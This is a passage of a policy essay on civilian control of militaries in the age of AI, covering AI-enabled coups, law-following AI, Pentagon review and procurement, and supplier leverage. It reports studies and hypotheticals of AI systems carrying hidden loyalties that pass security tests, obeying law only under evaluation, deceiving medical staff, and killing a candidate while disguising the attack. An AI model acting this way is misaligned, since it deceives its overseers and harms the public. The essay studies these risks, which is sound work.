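People who study coups see the freedom to depart from orders as a protection, though such departures have so far counted here as failures of control. Plotters can't take over a state without soldiers to hold the streets, officials to process their decrees, and a public that more or less goes along. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh described a coup as a coordination problem in which soldiers try to join whichever side they expect other soldiers to join, because ending up on the losing side is dangerous.

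A literature on resisting coups builds on this dependence, since plotters who hold the presidential palace gain little if nobody obeys them. Sharp and Jenkins's *The Anti-Coup* proposes that governments and civic groups prepare for resistance in advance through legislation, public education and plans for particular institutions. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) concludes from its cases that resisters should defend society rather than any particular building, by mobilizing widely, forming alliances, staying nonviolent and refusing to recognize the plotters' authority.

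The end of Zine el Abidine Ben Ali's rule in Tunisia shows how quickly obedience can collapse. On January 14, 2011, the government faced its biggest demonstration yet and took the unusual step of deploying an elite police unit to protect the Ministry of the Interior. According to Brewminate (2026), the mutiny began in that unit. Disobedience spread to other security forces as the protesters marched on toward the presidential palace, and Ben Ali fled the country the same day. The men who refused were armed police, not soldiers, but the president depended on them for force. The demonstrators could not have beaten the security forces in a fight, but they won because enough officers stopped obeying orders.

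Unlike soldiers, machines do not watch to see which side others are taking, and a crowd cannot persuade them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) count a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce", inside and outside government, among the significant safeguards against tyranny. They note that when an economy depends on many people's work, workers can also make a coup less profitable by resisting it. If loyal AI systems replaced enough soldiers, officials and workers, an aspiring dictator would need few people's consent.

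### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper considers AI more capable than people across most tasks and describes three new dangers.

The most direct danger is that political or military leaders replace their staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them, and so would no longer have to recruit supporters. Another is that someone inside an AI developer builds a hidden loyalty into a system, which then passes the military's security tests and serves that person once it is in use. The last is that a few officials or executives might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, weapons development, persuasion and hacking until nobody could stop them.

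These dangers apply to two kinds of coup that the theory of civilian control treats very differently. In a military coup, officers overthrow civilians, and everyone agrees that civilian control has failed. In a self-coup, an elected leader stays in power unlawfully by overriding the legislature and the courts. The armed forces are then carrying out a civilian's orders as he wishes, so nobody in uniform has shirked in Feaver's narrow sense. An army that obeyed the president perfectly would solve his problem of controlling the military, but it would make that problem much worse for Congress, which is also a principal.

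Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he sees legitimate uses for autonomous weapons in defending democracies but fears having too few "fingers on the button." Soldiers can question or refuse an unlawful command, but Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports his warning that a very small group, or even one leader, could in theory command ten million drones that carry out every order. Amodei has a commercial and political stake in limits on military AI, since his company has fought the Pentagon over them, but his argument does not depend on his motives.

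Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were writing about systems that could do nearly all of a military's work, and no army is close to having them yet. In the Iran campaign, software helped find and rank targets, but people flew the aircraft, loaded the bombs and ran the bases. Drones also need people to arm and repair them.

The risk could rise long before armed forces are fully automated. If a plot that once needed 5,000 willing soldiers needs only 200, its leader can choose them more carefully and keep the secret more easily. The people who remain may also know less about what they are helping to do. A soldier with a rifle can see the crowd in front of her, but a technician who charges batteries or installs an update may not find out what the drones were used for until afterward.

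### Disobedience that helps the commander

Disobedience can have value even when nobody is plotting anything. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can permit the kind of disobedience that helped prevent one. The best-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported incoming American missiles. He judged the warning false and reported a malfunction, where a more obedient officer might have reported an attack.

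Petrov's superiors had asked for reports of attacks, but they needed someone willing to doubt the computer. The case shows that a government's orders can conflict with its interests in a situation that nobody foresaw. Feaver's definition makes little allowance for this, because it treats what civilians asked for as the standard. The case does not prove that people must always remain in charge of such decisions, since a better warning system might have caught the error by itself.

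### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If the danger is that machines obey everyone who commands them, engineers might build machines that refuse some orders. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require this of AI agents, which they define as programs that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. They argue that an agent should be loyal to the person it works for but refuse illegal instructions. They call the alternative an "AI henchman," which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

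They argue that some human officials obey the law out of conscience, while others fear prosecution, a lawsuit or losing their job. An AI henchman has no conscience and nothing to lose, so the only remaining deterrent is the risk to its boss, and a henchman that hides its tracks well removes that too. In one of their invented cases, a government team of AI agents named Cyber SEAL Team Six carries out an order that a soldier would have a duty to disobey. The agents kill a political candidate by steering his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge, then disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers.

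Another of their examples concerns a prison warden who withholds medicine from a prisoner and so damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but not an AI warden, because the statute that allows such suits applies only to a "person." If the state is immune from suit and the AI deceived the medical staff, he may have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues would close such gaps partly by giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights. They would also bar AI agents from sensitive posts unless developers had shown that the agents reliably follow the law, much as the government already keeps many people with criminal convictions out of the armed forces.

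A machine that always refused to fire on a peaceful crowd would be a more reliable safeguard than human soldiers, who have often carried out massacres when ordered to. Some developers already aim for something like this. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, highlights a passage in *Claude's constitution*, the document Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behavior. The passage compares Claude to a human soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and directs it to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and notes that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A refusal by the public version of Claude is therefore weak evidence of what a military version would do.

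There are also technical reasons to doubt that AI agents will reliably obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether developers can align a system with the law, and warns that an agent may comply during evaluation and stop when oversight weakens. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) accepts that governments must verify that an agent obeys the law before they entrust it with power.

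Even if a model is verified before deployment, the people who control it can usually retrain it afterward. An army can discipline or replace a soldier who refuses an order, but that takes time and others will notice. Engineers could remove a refusal from every copy of a model with one update. A law-following army would therefore need strict control over who may change the software, and some way for people outside the chain of command to check which version is running.

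A machine can also refuse an unlawful order only if it recognizes the order as unlawful. If a commander labels protesters as armed insurgents and supplies false intelligence to match, the machine may classify the order as lawful. A soldier on the spot can see that the crowd is unarmed. A machine with cameras might detect this too, unless the commander has divided the work so that one program receives the images and another fires.

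### Several keys, and people in key posts

Governments could also preserve people's ability to refuse orders by requiring several people to authorize the use of automated forces. American nuclear forces require crew members to act together to launch a missile, which guards against a rogue officer. But the president alone decides whether to order a launch, and the rule for crews gives Congress no part in that decision. Requiring several people's authorization helps against a self-coup only if at least one of them is someone the president can't fire.

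Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to carry out a coup, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers helps most against hidden loyalties, because one dishonest developer could then corrupt only part of the force. It helps much less against a president who lawfully commands the whole force.

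Every added veto also gives someone a chance to shirk. An officer whose consent the system requires can withhold it to stop a coup or to block a lawful policy he dislikes, and he will probably describe both as a matter of principle. Civilians have the right to be wrong, so a rule that protects the constitution by letting officers reject bad policy would considerably weaken civilian control. One way to limit this loss of control is to require consent from many people only when armed machines operate inside the country. Such operations pose the greatest danger to elected government and seldom require a decision within seconds.

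Keeping people in key posts would preserve some capacity to refuse orders without giving anyone a new veto, but it is difficult to keep enough of them. Disobedience spread in Tunisia because many people held weapons and could see what their colleagues were doing. A leader who needs only ten people can fill those posts with loyalists. The people in those posts also need time to think. An officer who approves hundreds of strikes a day can hardly consider any one of them long enough to refuse it with good reason.

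Competition will push armies to remove these people anyway. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper machines should replace human operators, and that anyone who declines will look irresponsible. It suggests an unusual form of arms control, in which each country insists that its adversaries keep people in control of their forces. Verifying this in each other's software would be much harder than counting missiles, but governments share an interest in it because an enemy whose soldiers can refuse orders is less likely to start a war by mistake.

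O'Keefe and colleagues also consider banning or severely limiting governments' use of AI agents. They are skeptical, partly because citizens would lose the benefits of a more efficient government. The objection is stronger for an army, since its adversaries would not accept the same limit just because one country had.

### Who decides what is unlawful

A machine that refuses unlawful orders has to determine which orders are unlawful, and lawyers often disagree about that. Starting in September 2025, American forces destroyed boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, judged the strikes lawful. Many specialists in the law of war considered them unlawful killings, so a drone designed to follow the law would have had to apply one view or the other.

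An AI agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the legal order. In practice, its reading would also depend on how unelected engineers had trained it. An essay in Lawfare raises a related objection to Anthropic's document, asking where a company gets the authority to write anything called a constitution.

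Instead, the agent could predict how a court would rule. This ties its conduct to an institution that already has the authority to settle legal disputes. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let it count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since these can change the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind the executive branch, especially rules on the use of force abroad, so the agent would have few rulings on which to base its predictions.

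Third, the agent could accept the president's interpretation of the law, which binds the rest of the executive branch. It would then refuse an illegal order from a colonel but hardly ever one from the president, so it would protect the country from a military coup but not from a self-coup. O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle whether Congress could require the use of agents that reject the president's interpretation, or whether that would intrude on his constitutional authority.

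Courts could also become too powerful. If every government agent followed the latest ruling, one district judge could change the behavior of the whole force in an afternoon. To prevent that, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges randomly chosen from around the country hear such disputes first. A panel could not rule on a military strike in progress, but it could settle ongoing legal questions before a crisis.

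American military law has a narrower standard that designers could borrow. It lets soldiers presume an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Congress could write a short list of things no military system may do, like firing on unarmed crowds, arresting legislators or stopping the count of an election, and leave contested questions to people. Such a list would keep machines out of most policy disputes, leaving civilians free to make lawful mistakes. It would work poorly against a leader who words his orders carefully. He would tell his forces to restore order or protect the ballots, and whether that was legal would depend on facts he controls.

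### Obedience without constitutional control

China shows most clearly why obedience is a poor measure of what democracies want from their armed forces. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping directs it as chairman of the party's Central Military Commission. A state commission with the same name formally answers to the national legislature, but in practice the two are one body. Chinese soldiers swear to obey the party's leadership, whereas American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution. Political officers serve alongside commanders throughout the Chinese force.

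Xi is a party leader, not a career soldier, so by a minimal definition this is a strict form of civilian control. But Chinese voters cannot remove him, and no court can rule independently on his orders. The arrangement secures the army's obedience to a party, but constitutional control also requires limits on the people the army obeys.

In China, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused in May 1989 to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison. His army went into the city under other officers and fired on civilians. Xu's refusal failed because enough other people obeyed, whereas in Tunisia the disobedience spread.

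A party that fears another Xu has reason to want machines, and Xi has repeatedly shown that he distrusts his generals. In October 2025 the party announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission. But automation fits badly with subjective control, which works by making soldiers share the party's outlook. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) describes authoritarian states' reliance on their security forces as both a strength and a weakness, and notes that AI agents cannot feel positive support for a regime. Engineers can train a model to repeat the party's line, but political officers cannot win the loyalty of drones, which will follow whoever gains control of the system, including a rival of Xi's.

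AI that follows the law would not change this. China's National Defense Law places the armed forces under the party's leadership, so an AI weapon that followed Chinese law would obey the party. Machines that refuse unlawful orders can protect constitutional government only if the country's law already limits its rulers and someone independent of them can enforce it.

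## The view that oversight must move into design and procurement

In Feaver's theory, officers obey when they expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience. The threat of punishment has no effect on a program that picks targets. Some writers conclude that civilians must control such a program before anyone uses it, while officials are deciding what to buy and engineers are deciding how it will behave. This oversight works through requirements, training data, tests, contracts and approvals.

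### Punishment has no hold on software

Suppose civilians punish 80 percent of the shirkers they catch, and a punished officer loses 10. The earlier inequality then implies that an officer who gains 4 by shirking will obey only if the chance of detection exceeds 50 percent. Harsher punishment can make up for weaker monitoring. If the penalty were 20, the chance of detection would only need to exceed 25 percent.

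If a targeting program takes over the officer's job, both sides of the inequality are zero, so the model predicts nothing, although the program may still do something civilians did not want. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal-agent theory to civilian agencies and trace such departures to biased training data, mistakes in specifying the AI model and poorly defined goals, none of which a penalty can correct.

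Economists distinguish between an agent who slacks off after being hired and one who was the wrong choice from the start. Punishment deters slacking, but only screening keeps out the wrong agent. Control of software has to rely mostly on screening. If 20 of 100 candidate programs have a serious flaw and tests catch 15 of them, 85 programs pass and about 6 percent of those are flawed, compared with 20 percent without tests. Screening also matters more for software than for officers, because a flawed program makes the same mistake in every unit that runs it.

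Punishment still works on the people who make and buy the software. Suppose a supplier can save $4 million by not testing its software in a climate where the army seldom fights. Civilians would again punish 80 percent of the cases they discover, with a fine of $10 million. But the flaw will show only if a war breaks out in that climate, so the chance of detection may be 20 percent. The expected fine is then $1.6 million, less than the supplier saves by skipping the tests. Civilians could raise the fine above $25 million, or they could run the tests themselves before buying.

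The program office, which manages the purchase for the military, faces a similar temptation. Its superiors tend to judge it on cost and schedule, and its manager has often moved to another job by the time the system is used in combat.

### The argument for design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that design is the "primary locus of control" when the stakes are high. He thinks that in combat, higher stakes make it less important for a person to approve each decision, contrary to what many people assume, because someone with a few seconds and no more information than the machine can rarely correct it.

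Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. Most white vans are harmless, so the soldiers look at how it moves, when it appears and whether it is near a known danger. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that if they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. His argument leaves out cues that are regular but that nobody has recorded, such as an interpreter's knowledge that a local family is holding a funeral that day.

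His better argument concerns the trade-off between two mistakes, missing a real threat and attacking a harmless van. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass through an area in a month and 10 carry explosives. At a low threshold of suspicion, the software flags 9 of the 10, along with 40 harmless vans. At a higher threshold, it flags 6 of the 10 and only 4 harmless vans. Raising the threshold therefore spares 36 harmless vans but lets 3 more bombs through. No one can determine from statistics whether that is a good exchange.

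Santoro wants doctrine, rules of engagement and political authority to settle this balance in advance. Anyone who cares about civilian control should welcome that, because a defense secretary can read, argue about and change a threshold that officials set during design, whereas no civilian makes the choice if each soldier sets his own threshold on the spot.

Santoro would keep operators in the field to watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in the kinds of target it engaged. They would no longer second-guess each strike.

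Others accept that control is moving into design but are less pleased about it. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software sorts data and a person decides. By the fourth, people exercise their authority when they design and authorize the system, and responsibility spreads across everyone involved over the system's life. This removes deliberation at the point of action, so Annett and Giordano would require a human decision whenever an operation crossed a set threshold of escalation. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), from an international commission that the Dutch foreign ministry launched, also calls for legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage of development. But it would have engineers build systems so that human operators keep ultimate responsibility for every critical decision.

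### From Congress to the operator

Feaver's basic model has one principal and one agent. Many more people handle a military AI system, and at each step someone knows things that the people above them do not.

| Link | What it decides | What it knows that those above it do not |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Money and law | What classified briefings reveal and voters cannot see |
| Secretary and senior civilians | Policy, approvals and waivers | Which risks the Pentagon has accepted, and why |
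| Program office | Requirements, budget and schedule | Which requirements it relaxed to save time or money |
| Integrator | How the software connects to weapons, data and staff procedures | How the parts behave together |
| Supplier | Training data and model design | What the model learned from, and where it failed in the company's own tests |
| Commander | Where and when to use the system | How far conditions in the field differ from the tests |
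| Operator | When to switch the system on, rely on it or stop it | How it behaves day to day, and which warnings the crew has learned to ignore |

The table simplifies the American system, in which two lines of authority run down from the secretary. One goes through the military services and their program offices to the companies, and the other through the combatant commanders to the operators. The two lines seldom meet below the secretary. If an operator notices that the software keeps mistaking fishing boats for missile boats, she reports the error to commanders who did not buy the software, and the engineers who could fix it may not hear about it for months.

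Some of what Congress wants is also lost in the four handovers between Congress and the supplier. If each handover preserved 90% of it, the supplier would be working from about two-thirds of what Congress wanted, even if nobody shirked.

Civilians can shorten the chain or reach further down it. In the summer of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems, according to Williams's *Under new management* (2026). Congress can also write rules for the lower links itself, and a Senate panel took a step toward this by approving rules for AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

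### Integrators

The integrator is the least familiar link. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) uses the word for the people who fit an AI system into an existing organization. Integrators explain to developers how officers and ministers will use the system, and to users what its output means. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or user error and overlook the integrators' work.

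Müller and colleagues use two older technologies to show how much that work can matter. Airplanes existed from 1903, but no pilot landed one on a moving ship until 1917, and carriers became practical only after engineers added devices such as arrestor gear, ropes that catch a landing plane. The second example is Japanese naval codes in 1942, when the Japanese kept reusing the same codewords for places. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" meant Midway, so the Americans broadcast a false report that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, which revealed the target of their coming attack. Müller and colleagues think better training of the users would have prevented this.

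A more recent accident also fits their argument. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes it in an April 2026 paper on autonomous weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down an allied Tornado jet. The Army then had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. This safeguard failed when a tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The order triggered an automatic engagement, and the Patriot system shot down another friendly aircraft.

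Müller and colleagues focus mainly on AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, the decision that belongs most clearly to civilians. Integrators of these systems have an unusually vague goal. A navy can discover that its codes have failed when the enemy acts on its messages, but a government that starts a war based on an AI system's reading of enemy troop movements will never observe what would have happened otherwise. Ministers may not know what they want from the system beyond good advice, so the integrator has to turn their questions into something the model can answer, and in the process chooses assumptions that ministers may never see. Companies often do this work. In the Iran campaign, military staffs used Anthropic's model through Palantir's platform.

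### What civilians can settle in advance

In the earlier example of the attacks on merchant ships, the software excluded a small coastal battery that would have been a good target for a limited strike. Civilians could have prevented this with a sentence in the requirements, the document that specifies what companies must build. That sentence could have required the program to store every site it excluded and to let staff rank the sites again by the risk of widening the war. Adding this function after delivery would probably take a new contract.

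Training data determines where a government can rely on a system. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the image-recognition part of Maven was first trained on data from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Americans tried to use it to track the movement of refugees, but it was of little use until they gathered satellite images of Ukraine and trained it on those. Deciding which landscapes to collect images of is therefore partly deciding which wars to prepare for, though a program office may treat it as a technical matter.

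Rules of engagement become more detailed when engineers put them into code. An engineer programming a rule against strikes within 300 meters of a hospital must decide whether a village clinic counts, how old the map may be, and what the system should do if it knows the target's position only to within 100 meters. She has to answer all such questions beforehand, whereas an officer answers them as they arise. Her answers become the rule in practice, whether or not a lawyer or official reads them.

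Test criteria can also hide a choice. Suppose a program identifies objects correctly 98 percent of the time in deserts and 68 percent of the time in cities. If 90 percent of the test images show deserts and the rest show cities, its overall score is 95 percent. An official who requires only 95 percent overall will approve the program, even though it would fail a requirement of 95 percent in each environment. How well any test predicts behavior in war is a separate dispute.

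Contracts can give the government access to logs, the right to retest systems after each update, and control over changes. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to the government, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) seeks a guarantee that no supplier can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, the issue behind the "any lawful use" clause.

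These terms are easiest to win before signing. Wuttke and colleagues point out that governments often cannot make the take-it-or-leave-it offer that standard principal-agent models assume, because they depend on outside vendors and standardized tools. They add that taking a task back becomes harder once software has replaced the people who did it. They call this pattern "failure by success" because early gains hide the growing dependence. In their survey experiment in the United Kingdom, describing those gains made people trust the government more but feel less in control.

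### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's most formal check on design and procurement is Directive 3000.09. It dates from November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists January 2023 as the most recent update. The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each attack, but a defense official told NOTUS, a news site, that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop.

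Under the directive, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. An operator who sends a weapon after a particular formation of tanks has selected the target, but if he sends it to find any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects the target.

Such a weapon normally needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding (operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Two of the three approvers are therefore civilians each time. Because all three must agree, the vice chairman can block a weapon that both civilians want, although the secretary of defense outranks him and can change the policy.

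Before development, the three check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. Before fielding, they want evidence from realistic tests, trained operators, controls that those operators can readily understand, and a completed legal review. Engineers must also have shown that they can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change in the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review.

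The list is demanding, but the reviewers see a weapon fairly late because, outside the largest programs, formal development begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design. The services also first decide whether a weapon needs the review, so the people who want the weapon help determine whether it is reviewed. The deputy secretary can waive the requirement when there is an urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles are mostly exempt.

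Outsiders cannot judge how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In October 2023, DefenseScoop reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be subject to review. The Pentagon may have developed few weapons that qualify, or it may have reviewed several in secret.

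Decision-support software remains outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the definition should depend on what a system does and should include software that chooses targets and directs weapons to them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors a more modest update. Even the CSIS definition covers only systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A strict reading would still exclude software that ranks 400 sites and leaves the final choice to a commander, so nobody would have to review the ranking that dropped the coastal battery.

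The directive may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year afterward. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from caution to fast adoption. A week after the memorandum's release, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

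A faster process would still count as civilian control, since a president ordered it and a civilian secretary would sign it. But a check that the executive branch can rewrite alone gives Congress little protection when the two branches disagree.

### Certification before the contract

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that AI systems meet standards of privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The group argues that choices made before a system is fielded largely determine how well anyone can oversee it afterward. Oversight also becomes politically harder once a program is under contract, because the program acquires supporters and units that depend on it.

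Each system would come with a compulsory model card, a standard document that some AI companies already publish voluntarily. The card would list the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which testers validated the model, the model's documented failures, and the uses for which it should not be fielded. Program managers, operators and Congress would all have the same card, so some of what the supplier knows would reach Congress without being relayed through every level below it.

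The card would have to state when performance is likely to degrade, but the same paper argues that designers cannot reliably predict how a model will behave outside its training data. The card can therefore report only the gaps that designers already know about. Suppliers also update their models often, so a card written before the contract is awarded may soon describe a model that is no longer in use. The proposal would work better if every major update required a new card.

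Santoro wants good design to replace the approval of individual strikes as the main safeguard, while the group wants it to make that approval meaningful. The group would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers and an exemption for urgent defense. Five seconds seems too short given the group's own report that operators in the Patriot accidents could not effectively override the system when they had ten seconds or less. The group calls five seconds a deliberately conservative minimum.

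### Who answers for a bad design

If a commander bombs a school by mistake, investigators know whose decision to examine. Santoro concedes that this is harder to establish when a system's design determines the outcome. He would extend the distinctions that armed forces already draw between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to the engineers who design the system and the officials who buy it. An engineer who followed established procedures would face different consequences from one who ignored a known failure.

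Military justice cannot easily do this, because a court-martial generally has no power over a company's civilian engineers. Lawsuits are difficult too, because in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many claims over design flaws. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. This gives a supplier a reason to disclose the flaws it has found but little reason to look for more. Closer government involvement in design can also reduce the supplier's liability.

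The defense official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." This keeps a person accountable, since software cannot be. But if no one else is accountable, the heaviest penalty may fall on an operator who had no say in setting the threshold that led to the mistake.

### Unforeseen wars and unelected engineers

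Critics of design-based control point out that designers cannot foresee how a war will unfold. Enemies learn what the software looks for and change their tactics. Political aims also shift during a war, which is the basis of Cohen's case for constant civilian questioning. A threshold that made sense in peacetime may be wrong by the second week of fighting.

Santoro replies that people find novel situations just as hard. If a situation is too strange for a model trained on extensive data, he doesn't expect one exhausted operator with seconds to decide to do better. This argument is persuasive for missile defense, where nobody has time to think, but weaker for the white van. A soldier who finds a situation strange can hold fire, call an interpreter or ask her commander, whereas a model may give a confident answer without any sign that the situation is unlike its training data. Engineers can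 program a system to stop when it is uncertain, but that helps only if the system can detect its uncertainty.

The critics also object that unelected engineers end up making policy. The program that ranked the coastal battery 75th used criteria for a target's value that somebody at a company or program office had supplied. Officials who tell a supplier to make a system "appropriate" or "proportionate" leave the supplier to decide what those words mean.

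Defenders answer that civilians should choose the values and leave the coding to engineers, just as politicians do not draft every rule of engagement themselves. A written threshold may be easier to control than a soldier's instinct, since a congressional committee can ask in a closed hearing why it is 0.7 and not 0.9. Secrecy does not prevent this, because some members of Congress already review classified programs.

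This approach works only if civilians keep reviewing the settings. A threshold chosen in 2026 may still govern strikes in 2030, under a president who has never heard of it. The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram weapons quickly, which helps, but the same ability would let a careless secretary loosen a limit overnight. A new secretary would also need to know which of several thousand settings have political consequences, and the people best able to tell him often work for the company that sold the system.

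## The view that a few companies hold too much of the expertise

Huntington, Cohen and Feaver wrote about two parties, the civilians who decide and the officers who advise and obey. Some writers now argue that suppliers have become a third party, with influence over military operations but no place in the chain of command.

Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, argues that technology, data and talent have moved from governments to companies since the late twentieth century, while political accountability has stayed with governments. Voters can remove a president but not Elon Musk or the directors of Anthropic, who may be able to decide where a satellite link works or what a model will help with. Feaver's remedies don't fit them either, because an officer who ignores an instruction breaks a duty, while a company that turns down work is usually exercising a right. The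 most the government can normally do is sue the company or buy elsewhere.

The government helped concentrate this expertise in a few companies. Toh and Mullins recall in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that American planners in the Second World War dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly left technology development to private firms and gave up much of its ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases.

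### Four kinds of leverage

A supplier can have leverage because it knows how its model behaves, sets the model's defaults and refusals, controls updates and access, or is hard to replace. A supplier may have one of these sources of leverage without the others.

A company that trains a model knows which data it used and which tests the model failed, while the customer mostly sees answers. In contracts from July 2025, the Pentagon tried to buy some of this knowledge. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on coming advances and forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments. Feaver worried about officers knowing things that civilians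 don't, but here both groups depend on what the seller tells them.

Developers also train models to decline some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, won't rank targets for a drone strike. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that this was a draft and that the final contract has no such clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI says it is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon and a supplier were negotiating how often a military system should refuse requests, and the papers became public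 only through a lawsuit.

A model's default assumptions are harder to notice than its refusals. Suppose a planner asks a model for ways to protect merchant ships and doesn't mention how much risk the government will accept. The model has to assume a level of risk, and that assumption may come from training that the company designed for office workers and students.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can change it overnight, restrict it, raise the price or end the service. Even an improved version can cause trouble, because it makes different mistakes from the ones users have learned to catch. The company has less leverage when the model runs on a closed government network, where the company may not see what happens. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school.

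How much this concentration of expertise matters depends on how hard a supplier is to replace. Suppose a company insists on a restriction that the Pentagon would pay $50 million to avoid. If changing suppliers takes seven months and costs $20 million a month in disrupted work, switching would cost $140 million, so the Pentagon accepts the restriction. If it takes two months, switching would cost $40 million, so the Pentagon changes suppliers. Both sides can estimate these costs, so a company that is hard to replace can get its terms accepted without making threats.

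### Chips, money and people

Ownership of AI computing power is increasingly concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. A company that supplies a model may therefore depend on a cloud company that could cut off its computing power.

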